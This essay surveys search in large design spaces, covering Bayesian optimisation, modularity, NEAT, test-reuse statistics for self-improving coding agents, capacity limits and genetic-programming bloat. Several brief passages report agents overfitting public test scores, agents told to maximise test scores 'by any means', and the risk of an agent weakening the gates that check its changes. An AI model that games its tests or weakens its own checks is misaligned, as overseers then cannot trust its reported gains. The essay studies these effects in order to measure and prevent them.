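*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. In 2013 Ziyu Wang and colleagues showed that, when few dimensions matter, this method can search only a random low-dimensional slice of the space. They used it to optimise a test function with a billion dimensions, only two of which had any effect.

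More recent work suggests that the difficulty of searching high-dimensional spaces came partly from the models. These models assume a distance within which one design's score helps predict another's, and in 2024 Carl Hvarfner, Erik Hellsten and Luigi Nardi argued that the usual distance was too short for high-dimensional spaces. In a cube with sides of length 1, two random points are about 0.5 apart in two dimensions and about 10 apart in 600, so a model that learns only from close neighbours learns almost nothing from any trial in the larger space. When the researchers scaled the assumed distance with the square root of the number of dimensions, ordinary Bayesian optimisation matched or beat many methods designed for large spaces. However, scores still have to vary smoothly over those longer distances. If they depend on sharp interactions among many settings, a few hundred trials won't reveal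 the pattern.

### Modules that contain a change

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained the value of modules in 1962 with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. Customers often phone, and whenever a watchmaker answers, his unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so each watch takes 111 assemblies.

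Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. By Simon's figures, Tempus completes 44 attempts in a million and Hora completes nine in ten, so Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. That estimate is rough, and counting every part placed gives a ratio of about 2,000. The gap widens quickly as the number of parts grows. If the watches had twice as many parts, Tempus would take about 23,000 times as long as before, and Hora only about twice as long.

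Simon's story is about building something without losing finished work. Wagner and Altenberg applied a similar idea to *evolvability*, the ability of random variation to sometimes produce improvements. They call an organism modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. Their example is the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. When researchers activated it in the wings, legs and antennae, complete eyes grew there, and the parts of each eye still fitted together. In a modular organism, improvements to one module rarely undo improvements to another. In the McNerney model's terms, the number of parts can grow while the number that must change together stays small.

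Wagner and Altenberg also discuss how a growing system could become modular. Altenberg had simulated genomes that gained random new genes and tended to keep those that disturbed existing functions least while supplying variation where it was useful. These genomes became modular. A coding agent that accepts a new tool only if all its old tests still pass applies a similar filter. Wagner and Altenberg thought too little was known to judge how well this and other explanations fit real organisms.

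One of those explanations may suit self-improving programs better than animals. A gene that makes other genes easier to improve can spread along with the improvements it makes possible, but sexual reproduction soon separates it from them. An agent that copies and edits its best version doesn't mix code from different versions, so a revision that makes its code easier to change can stay with the improvements that follow.

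Even so, keeping interactions few doesn't guarantee a route to the best design. Srivastava and colleagues explain that in NK landscapes where each part interacts with a small, fixed number of others, uphill routes between distant designs disappear as the number of parts grows. Somewhere along the way, some parts will improve the design only if they change together, and no change elsewhere can remove that requirement. Modularity limits damage, but a search that changes one part at a time may still need a new option inside the module, or the ability to change several of the module's parts at once.

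### Starting small and adding structure

NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, enlarges its design space gradually. The first networks connect inputs directly to outputs. Later mutations adjust weights, add connections or insert a node into an existing connection. The connection into the new node gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it keeps the old weight, so the network behaves much as it did before.

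A new structure often scores badly until its weights have adapted. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. NEAT also numbers each structural addition so that it can line up matching parts when it combines two networks.

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed these features one at a time and tested the results on a standard control task, balancing two poles on a moving cart:

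| Version | Average evaluations to solve the task | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No combining of networks | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| No species | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth | 30,239 | 80% |

NEAT benefited from adding structure during the search, but also from starting small and giving new structures time to adapt. A version that started with random structures needed more than six times as many evaluations as full NEAT, even though it could still add structure later.

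The table can't show that growth is necessary, because every version used NEAT's method for changing weights. In 2003 Christian Igel solved the same task with a fixed network in an average of 895 evaluations. He used CMA-ES, a search method that learns from earlier trials which combinations of weight changes tend to improve results. On this task, a better search method in a fixed space helped more than adding structure did.

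Across these cases, enlarging the design space helps when old designs keep working and the search gets a usable signal about which new options to adopt. The signal matters as much as keeping old designs working, since part C trapped a search without damaging any existing design. A coding agent can rerun its old tests to check that existing designs still work. To choose among new tools, it needs tests that distinguish useful tools from ones that scored well by chance.

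## Can a system add options faster than its tests can judge them?

The number of test cases a system needs to tell useful additions from lucky ones depends little on how many designs it compares and much more on whether earlier test results influenced those designs.

Suppose 1,000 versions of a coding agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and an engineer tests each on 50 tasks. If luck affects each version separately, the best one will typically solve about 36 tasks, or 72%. The engineer sees a 22-point gain, but no version is better than the others. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

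### Judging a fixed list of designs

If the test cases are independent draws from the tasks that matter, and each gives a score between 0 and 1, the chance that one design's average over *n* cases is off by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). With *K* designs, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most *K* times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk *δ* and solving for *n* gives

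*n* = ln(2*K*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

Judging every design to within one percentage point, with a 5% risk of any larger error, takes about 18,400 test cases for one design, 53,000 for a thousand and 87,500 for a million. Going from a thousand designs to a million adds only 65% to the number of cases, whereas halving the allowed error *ε* quadruples it. Adding options therefore requires relatively few extra test cases if someone fixes the list before looking at any results.

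The totals are still far too large for self-improving agents to run in practice. Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent took 104 seconds per problem in round 12, and at that pace 53,000 problems would take about 64 days of running time for each version. A small test set can still steer a search towards real gains, though it can't guarantee them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) used just 48 tasks from one programming benchmark and 64 from another to steer agents that rewrite their own code. With 64 tasks, the formula guarantees a single design's score only to within 17 points. Yet on 100 problems that the search had not used, the agents it chose averaged 87.0% over twelve runs, compared with 81.2% for the agent it started from.

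### Designs that depend on earlier results

A self-improving agent usually sees some test results before it proposes its next design. Its list of designs then depends on the test set, so *K* can't simply be the number of designs it tried. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) instead count every design that could arise. If the agent learns only whether each design beat the best so far, each possible sequence of answers leads to one next design, so all the possible designs can be counted without looking at the test set. The formula then works with this count as *K*.

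For a search of 700 trials, as long as Karpathy's, and the same *ε* and *δ*, the numbers are:

| What the search learns from the test set | Designs to cover | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 700 | 51,000 |
| Whether each design is a new best, with at most 20 new bests | about 7 × 10³⁶ | 443,000 |
| The same, with any number of new bests | about 5 × 10²¹⁰ | 2.4 million |

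The middle row covers only the designs that become the new best. In the last row, every further trial adds about 3,500 cases, so the total grows linearly with the number of trials rather than logarithmically.

Numerical scores make the problem worse because they reveal more than a yes or no. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) presents a remedy based on differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single data point can affect an answer. The data needed then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of questions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, answering more than about *n*² such questions from *n* data points can take an impractical amount of computation. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a test set that can check far more results, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit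 too often.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, applied the counting method to self-improving systems. Their rule, REUSE, tells the system only which change it accepted, if any, and demands stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is roughly

√(2*dL*/*n*),

where *d* is the share of test cases on which the old and new versions get different results, and *L* rises with the number of rounds and accepted changes. With 2,000 test cases, eight proposals a round and *d* at 5%, this comes to 1.9 points in the first round. By round 200, after three accepted changes, it is 4.5 points. A fixed test set can therefore slow a system down even if improvements are as common as before, because a gain that would have counted early on is now too small to confirm. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a class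 of rules that accept changes above some threshold, the threshold has to rise at a similar rate to prevent false acceptances.

### How much luck gets through

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own task instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small, reused test set. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 other items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. In a separate preregistered study, the final instructions' scores on the reused test set were 13 to 20 points too high when it had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

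More test items led to better instructions when the task was to classify questions, but not when it was to solve school mathematics problems. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better than the simple rule over whole runs, possibly because an instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the simple rule becomes stricter by itself. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the cause.

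Sun and colleagues also found that accepting false improvements can do little harm. They had a language model propose changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land, in thirty runs of 200 rounds each. With 2,000 test cases, a rule that always kept the best-scoring change accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no real improvement. An evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, accepted 89 such changes, and REUSE accepted none. Yet on unseen data, the simple rule's final programs beat the original by 7.04 points and REUSE's beat it by 7.02. A cruder statistical correction also accepted no false improvements, but it rejected so many real ones that its programs gained only 2.35 points.

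Bertran and colleagues offer an explanation for why extensive searching often causes little overfitting. They had agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, then gave fresh agents a description of the winning approach in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The fresh agents largely matched the original results without access to the test set. A description that short can't carry much accidental detail about particular test cases. The researchers also gave some agents direct access to the test data and told them to maximise their scores by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the resulting models scored more than 10% better on that data than on unseen data, and the fresh agents couldn't reproduce the advantage.

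So a language model seems to propose mostly familiar designs, and the number of such designs is far smaller than the numbers in the table. This protection may weaken if an agent builds hundreds of its own tools and its designs take longer to describe.

Some developers try to reduce testing. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing as the main bottleneck in the running time of self-improving coding agents, and adds a language model that compares pairs of proposed changes. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and combines changes after inspecting their code, without scoring each one on tasks. The resulting agent solved 73.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. Skipping the scores avoids the winner's curse, because no change can be chosen for a lucky score, but the method relies on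 a model's ability to judge code by reading it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, study the opposite approach, in which every change requires a statistical certificate, and find a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and running more tests.

### Capacity without a limit

Counting designs works only if there are finitely many of them. For infinite families of designs, statisticians use *capacity*, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

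Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree *d* have a capacity of *d* + 1, which means they can give any *d* + 1 numbers any combination of labels. Suppose the learner raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has. With 20 examples, it can reach a perfect score at degree 19 even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. In that case, the final polynomial does no better than guessing on new numbers.

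Wang and colleagues divide self-modifications along five axes, according to what changes:

| Axis | What changes | Effect on the models the system can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The learning procedure, such as its step sizes | Searches the same models differently |
| Representational | The features, memories or kinds of model available | Adds models |
| Architectural | The wiring between parts, or the routing of tasks to tools | Adds models if the new wiring can express more |
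| Substrate | The machine and memory that the system runs on | Usually none, but too little memory can make learning impossible |
| Metacognitive | The rule for choosing and approving changes | Determines which models the system gets to |

Their main theorem states that a self-modifying learner keeps a strong learning guarantee if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of the set of all models it could ever reach. A class of models has this guarantee if, for any accuracy short of perfection, some fixed number of examples is enough to get that close to the best model in the class with high probability, wherever the data come from. Limiting the capacity at each step is not enough, because a class with only one model has zero capacity, but a learner that can move between infinitely many such classes may be able to fit anything. The proof applies standard results about fixed classes to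 the whole reachable set, so the new idea is mainly to measure the capacity of that set.

Wang and colleagues propose a *two-gate rule* that keeps a system within the limit. It accepts a change only if both of these conditions hold:

- The error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2*ε* + *τ*, where *ε* is the largest likely error in any model's score and *τ* is the smallest real gain worth having.
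- The new class of models lies inside a family whose capacity is at most *K*, and whose boundaries someone set before looking at the validation data.

The old and new scores may each be wrong by up to *ε*, in opposite directions, so a measured gain of 2*ε* + *τ* implies a real gain of at least *τ*. Because *ε* covers every model in the family, the system can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes. But it will eventually run out of changes it can accept. If its error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and *τ* is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 changes.

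The rule can also be very demanding. Up to a constant factor, *ε* is √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*). If that factor is 1, *ε* is about 10 points for a family with a capacity of 100 and a validation set of 10,000 cases, so the system would reject any measured gain below 20 points. Lowering that threshold to 2 points would take about a million cases.

It is also unclear how to measure a real agent's capacity. If the agent writes Python, limiting the length of its code makes the number of possible programs finite. But that count includes every possible string of the allowed length, so by the formula for a fixed list, every extra 1,000 bytes allowed would require about 28 million more test cases at one-point precision. Wang and colleagues call the design of usable capacity measures an open problem. They also warn that the guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gates, so something has to protect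 the rule from the agent's changes.

### Why large networks still work

Many neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet they do well on new data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training methods that favour some solutions over others, to useful assumptions built into the networks, and to data that are much easier to learn from than the worst case. The guarantee in their theorem has to hold for every possible source of data, including one that assigns labels at random, so a system that loses the guarantee may still get better at handling the data it actually encounters.

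Wang and colleagues reply that a fixed network differs from a system that can repeatedly raise its own capacity on the same evidence. This difference is a good reason to check such a system on new data, but it doesn't show that the system will get worse. They do prove that some learners will keep adding capacity until the guarantee no longer holds, but the proof assumes that the learner's objective rewards extra capacity in itself, as well as a good fit to the data.

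The theory's other main assumption, that examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, may make it too optimistic. An agent may collect tasks as it works, write some of its own tests or face different problems after each upgrade. Even a strict limit on capacity would not be enough to prove that such an agent's gains are real.

### When gains have to shrink

Even with perfect tests, a system can run out of improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that if a system's quality starts at *V*₀ and can never exceed *B*, its future gains can total at most *B* − *V*₀. An agent that scores 50 out of 100 can have at most 50 rounds that each gain a point or more, and if the rounds continue forever, its gains must shrink towards zero.

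If a system can reach only a fixed set of designs, and their quality is bounded, its improvement has a ceiling. To keep gaining at least some fixed amount per round, the system must keep enlarging that set, but even this may not be enough, because new designs may bring smaller and smaller gains. If the score has a maximum, as it does on most benchmarks, no amount of growth can sustain the gains. The system can improve without limit only on an open-ended measure, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. On such a measure, diminishing returns don't always imply a ceiling. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any limit.

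Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent's reachable set can grow even if nobody retrains its language model, because the agent can rewrite its *scaffold*, the software around the model, such as its prompts, tools and tests. For example, an agent held up by an unreliable test might write a script that runs the test in isolation. The agent can then reuse the script in later rounds to check changes it couldn't check before. They assume the unchanged model still sets some final ceiling, but they haven't measured the growth or the ceiling. Running several agents and picking the best answer adds trials per unit of time, one of the three factors, so it reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

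Their first data set comes from two of Anthropic's Claude models, which had four rounds each to fix 55 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. After the first attempt, the share of tests passed by the best solution so far changed as follows:

| Model | Gain in second round | Gain in third round | Gain in fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (weaker) | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
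| Sonnet (stronger) | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |

These averages include problems the agent had already solved, which could not improve further, and the remaining problems were harder. Either fact could explain part of the decline. The agents were also revising their answers, not their own code or tools, so this was not self-modification. The results fit the prediction for a fixed reachable set but can't show what happens when the set grows.

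The second data set covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, by programmers at the same company, showed a similar pattern. On average, each commit changed about 0.77 times as much code as the one before in the AI-assisted sessions, and 0.86 times as much in the earlier ones. People often make large changes first and then polish them, which would produce this pattern without any fixed reachable set. The amount of code changed is also a poor measure of how much a program improved.

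Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to separate these explanations. It would keep the model the same and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Each scaffold would work on the same tasks in every round, even after solving them. The researchers would record each scaffold's gain per round and, as a rough measure of its reachable set, the share of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts.

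If the hypothesis is right, the first three versions should level off, with the better-equipped ones reaching a higher level, and only the tool-writing version could keep raising its limit during a run. If all four solve the same share of tasks, the extra tools do not enlarge the reachable set. If the gains shrink with every set of tools as they did for the programmers before AI, ordinary editing habits would be enough to explain the slowdown.

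## What happens when evolved programs are allowed to grow?

Experiments with self-improving agents usually last for tens or hundreds of rounds. In *genetic programming*, which evolves computer programs by random variation and selection, some runs have lasted a million generations. The programs can keep growing, which lets the search reach ever longer designs, but most of the added code has no effect.

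### How genetic programming works

The computer scientist John Koza set out the standard method in a 1992 book. Each program is a tree. The function at the root gives the program's output, the functions below it supply its inputs, and the leaves are constants or the program's own inputs. The tree for (*x* × *x*) + 1 has an addition at the root, with a multiplication and the number 1 below it. A run then goes through these steps:

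1. The system generates a population of small random trees.
2. It runs every program on a set of test cases and gives it a score, called its fitness.
3. It selects parents, for example by drawing seven programs at random and taking the best.
4. It makes each child from two parents by *crossover*: it copies the first parent, removes a random branch and puts a random branch of the second parent in its place. Some systems also use *mutation*, which replaces a branch with a newly generated one.
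5. The children replace the old population, and the system returns to step 2.

Suppose the parents are (*x* × *x*) + 1 and (*x* − 2) × (*x* + 3). If crossover replaces the 1 in the first with *x* + 3 from the second, the child is (*x* × *x*) + (*x* + 3). The child has seven nodes (functions, inputs and constants), two more than its first parent.

The list of functions and inputs stays fixed during a run, so a program can gain new combinations of parts but no new kinds of part. The number of possible programs still rises quickly with length. With four functions that take two inputs each, and six inputs to choose from, there are about 415,000 trees with three functions and about two billion with five. Researchers use the term *bloat* for program growth without a matching gain in performance.

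### Why programs bloat

The oldest explanation is that inactive code protects working code. If a program multiplies a branch by zero, nothing inside that branch affects the output, so a crossover there does no harm. Most crossovers that do change the output make it worse. If a program has 100 working nodes and no others, every crossover changes working code. If it also has 9,900 inactive nodes, only about one crossover in a hundred does, so its children are more likely to work as well as it does. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes a related effect. Inactive code tends to sit in small branches near the leaves, so a crossover that replaces one of these branches adds more code than it removes, on average, and leaves the score unchanged.

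*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews two other explanations. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1998 that bloat occurs because there are so many long programs. For example, *x*, *x* + 0 and *x* + 0 + 0 all give the same output, and more zeros can always be added. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly keeps children that score the same as their parents, and a search that wanders among equally good programs will mostly find long ones. Langdon and Poli also found that the distribution of scores hardly changes beyond a certain length. Past that point, enlarging the space hardly affects a random program's chance of beating the current score, but each trial takes longer to run.

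Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed the third explanation, crossover bias, in 2007. Crossover leaves the average size of programs unchanged but produces many small programs and a few large ones. Suppose it turns four programs of 10 nodes into programs of 2, 4, 12 and 22 nodes, which still average 10. If a program needs at least five nodes to do anything useful, selection discards the two smallest, and the average rises to 17.

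More than one of these effects can operate in the same run, and the evidence does not separate them well. Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat when selection ignored fitness, but all three explanations predict this. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* reports an observation that favours protection: genetic programming performed significantly worse when earlier researchers removed the inactive code in every generation. Some bloat may therefore help a search keep what it has already found.

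### Langdon's long runs

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let programs grow for far longer than anyone had before. Each program had six inputs and had to use two of them to select which of the other four to output. A perfect program scored 64, one point for each possible combination of inputs. Programs were built from four logic functions, and every child was made by crossover, without mutation.

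In the main experiments the population was 500, and a run ended when a program reached a million nodes. In one run this took 5,355 generations. By generation 312 every program had a perfect score, yet the programs kept growing. One typical program in generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which only 141 affected its output, so a random crossover would land on working code about once in 120. By generation 4,000 the largest program had 328,723 nodes. The working code of the population occupied 721 positions around the root, and almost all the programs had 82 of these in common.

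Much of the protection came from branches that gave the same output on all 64 tests. For instance, a branch that combines an input with its opposite through AND always gives 0, and code further down seldom changes that. In the 500 generations after generation 312, crossover changed only code below such a constant in 99.6% of children, and about 0.4% of those children lost their perfect score. Roughly 40% of the few children with changes elsewhere lost theirs. Growth continued because 90% of the failed children had a first parent of below-average size, so the average size rose slowly as selection removed them.

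Langdon reasoned that this process must eventually stop. In a large enough program, crossover hits the working code less than once per generation. No child then fails, selection has nothing to act on, and program size drifts up and down at random. This should happen at a size of about

population × nodes of working code,

which for 500 programs with 497 working nodes each is roughly 250,000. To test the idea, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 programs for up to 100,000 generations without a size limit. The formula predicted a turning point near 25,000 nodes. The largest program in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average program was never more than 6% of that maximum size. Across the runs, the median of the average size was 42,507. That is a fair match for a rough formula, although Langdon had to assume the amount of working code, and only two of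 the ten runs ever found a perfect program.

These runs show how programs bloat, but they can't show whether bloat slows improvement, because a population with a perfect score has nothing left to improve. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) therefore uses a task on which the score can almost always get a little better. Each program's score was its average error in matching the polynomial *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*² at 48 points. In ten runs with populations of 4,000 programs, the best program typically improved more than a thousand times over several thousand generations, by smaller and smaller amounts. That is on the order of one improvement for every ten thousand programs tried. Most runs were still producing improvements near the end, when the largest programs were approaching 15 million nodes.

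In longer runs with only 48 programs, the trees' size repeatedly rose and fell sharply. Four of the eleven runs reached a million generations, and the other seven ran out of memory. The largest program had almost 400 million nodes. In one run, over 90% of the programs ended up with five nodes.

Enormous programs can keep improving, but more and more slowly. Langdon (2024) attributes the slowdown to huge trees becoming more robust as they grow, so that fewer and fewer crossovers have any effect. But some slowdown would occur anyway as the error approaches zero, as it does in the McNerney model even for a design with a single part. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with programs of a fixed size.

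### Why deep changes disappear

Langdon (2022) measured this robustness directly in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*. Each of ten runs produced a program, of between 771 and 131,159 nodes, for calculating the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Five of the programs gave the first 20 numbers without error. Langdon then took the programs' 487,186 nodes one at a time and, on each of the 20 test cases, replaced the value computed at that node with a random whole number. Of these 9,743,720 disruptions, 99.7% left the program's output unchanged. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost the same result.

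The chance that a disruption survived fell exponentially with the number of levels it passed through, to between about e^(−*k*/3) and e^(−*k*/5) after *k* levels, depending on the program. Each level therefore stopped 18 to 28% of the disruptions that reached it, and after 14 to 23 levels one in a hundred remained. Most disruptions that changed the output began within four to nine levels of the root.

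This happens because most operations lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so you can't tell from the 8 which pair produced it. If an operation gives the same result after one of its inputs changes, the change has no further effect. Multiplication by zero, the extreme case, accounted for a fifth of the small disruptions that stopped at the same point in all 20 tests. The rest stopped at a function that looks up an earlier number in the sequence and returns a default value if the position is invalid.

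The exact figures are specific to this task, because a lookup with a default value is unusually good at absorbing errors, but the general pattern also appears elsewhere. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022), Langdon generated random polynomials with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications, and found that small changes deep inside them seldom affected the result on any of 1,501 test cases. Information about the change is lost when the computer rounds each result to fit into 32 bits. These polynomials had not evolved, so their depth was enough to make them robust without selection for protective code.

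Robustness of this kind also blocks improvement, because the search scores a change only by its effect on the program's output. If a change deep in the tree leaves the output the same on every test, the score stays the same whether the change was good or bad. Banzhaf and Bakurov likewise conclude that inactive code makes a program harder to damage and equally harder to improve. In terms of the three factors, the hit rate can't exceed the share of trials that change some output. If crossovers changed the output as rarely as the disruptions in the Fibonacci programs did, at most about three in a thousand could be hits. Trials per hour also fall, since longer programs usually take longer to run.

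Most changes to a deep program have no effect, so the fitness landscape is flat. This is nearly the opposite of the difficulty in the NK model, where interdependence makes the landscape rugged.

### Controlling growth

Engineers have many ways to keep programs small. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) lists limits on size or depth, rules that reject changes which leave the score the same, and a preference for the smaller of two programs with equal scores.

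That last rule can hinder improvement. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses a task on which the score rises only after a program has gained several copies of the right symbol. A single copy makes the program longer without changing the score, so a preference for small programs tends to remove it before the next copy arrives. The search has to drift through equally good designs to reach a better one, like a population in Gavrilets's holey landscape.

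Doing nothing about size can be cheap, at least on simple problems. Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, proved this for a test problem called MAJORITY. The leaves of each tree are copies of *n* variables and their negations. A variable adds a point to the score if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. The search keeps a single program. At each step it adds, deletes or replaces one or more random leaves, and it accepts the result unless the score falls. If the first program has *T* leaves, the expected number of steps to a perfect score grows as follows:

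- With a preference for smaller programs, it grows in proportion to *T* + *n* log *n*.
- Without one, it grows no faster than *T* log *T* + *n*(log *n*)³.

Bloat therefore slows the search by at most some logarithmic factors, and perhaps by less, since the second expression is only an upper limit. But this search has no crossover, and it is as likely to delete a leaf as to add one. The internal nodes of these trees also only join the leaves, so a change has as much effect at the bottom of the tree as near the root. The proof does not cover the loss of information that makes deep arithmetic programs hard to change.

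For programs of that sort, depth seems to matter more than size. In the Fibonacci experiment, Langdon judged that most single changes deeper than five to seven levels have no visible effect on the output. Langdon (2023) later used floating-point functions chosen because they lose little information, and found that trees improved most readily at depths of 10 to 100. Evolved trees tend to be shaped like random ones, and a random tree with *s* nodes has a depth of about √(2π*s*), so depths of 10 to 100 correspond to roughly 16 to 1,600 nodes. That is a tiny fraction of the sizes in the long runs.

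A much larger program would need a different shape. Langdon proposes an open structure, like a sponge or a mangrove swamp, in which many small trees each stay close to the environment that tests them. By the same formula, a single tree with a million nodes is about 2,500 levels deep, while 10,000 trees with 100 nodes each would be about 25 deep. Programmers do something similar when they test the modules of a large program separately, and Langdon suggests that information loss helps to explain why testing the whole program works less well. But testing each part directly requires knowing what that part should do, and a score for the whole program doesn't provide that information.

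### Do language models escape bloat?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems replace random crossover with a language model, which reads a program and its score and writes a changed version. The model can recognise and delete dead code. Programs also don't need dead code to protect them from crossover at random points, since the model selects where to make changes. The usual causes of bloat should therefore be weaker.

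The code still grows in some systems. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) followed language models as they repeatedly revised optimisation algorithms. The code tended to become longer, especially when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it. On two tasks, finding the minimum of unknown functions and packing items into bins, more complex algorithms generally scored better, so some of this growth may have helped. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, simpler algorithms did better. These are correlations, and some changed direction depending on the language model.

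Asking for simpler code can stop programs from growing. Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, compared six versions of one such system. The version told only to refine and simplify kept its code about the same length or shortened it, but did not find the best algorithms. The most successful version combined that instruction with requests for entirely new algorithms, and always built on the best algorithm so far. Its code did not bloat either. Another version used the same two instructions but kept a population of four and could lose its best algorithm between generations, and it did worse. So controlling length was not enough, and how the system chose which algorithms to keep also mattered. The study used one language model and only five runs per version.

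Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined a much larger set of 121 runs, each with 100 rounds, across four systems, five language models and 16 tasks. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the first one. On programming-contest tasks, which began with long programs, the length hardly changed. The growth on mathematical tasks was much smaller than in Langdon's runs, but the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. Growing by a third over six edits is about 5% per edit, which would compound to more than a hundredfold over 100 edits if it continued. Nobody knows whether it would, and in ordinary genetic programming, Nicholas McPhee found that results from the first 100 generations were not a safe guide to the first 3,000.

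Some of the gains in these runs were misleading. On the contest tasks, the systems could see only a public score. When the researchers rescored the programs on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. In the mathematical runs, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune the numerical constants in programs from the middle of these runs, with just 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run, which means much of the later search achieved no more than tuning could have.

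About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Part of the repetition is probably harmless, because undoing a trial change restores the old line. Deleted lines also accumulate over a run, which makes matches more likely. Still, restoring old code uses rounds that could have gone to new designs.

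The language model itself may cause some of this repetition. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so that selection played no part. The programs steered an agent around a grid. The researchers counted how many different programs appeared, and how many different structures, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. For comparison, they also made 300 random mutations of the traditional kind, in trees at most four levels deep. The results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite depended heavily on the wording of the instruction:

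| How the program was changed | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | about 270 | 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most of the 50 instructions the researchers tried led to heavy repetition. In 87% of the sequences, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures in 300 steps, and some sequences eventually alternated between two programs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. The researchers tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it.

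A model that keeps returning to a few familiar structures is unlikely to bloat a program, but it can reach only a small set of designs, however large the design space is. The experiment probably overstates this problem for working systems, because its toy language is far simpler than Python and selection may push a model beyond those familiar structures. In their comparison of models, Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once.

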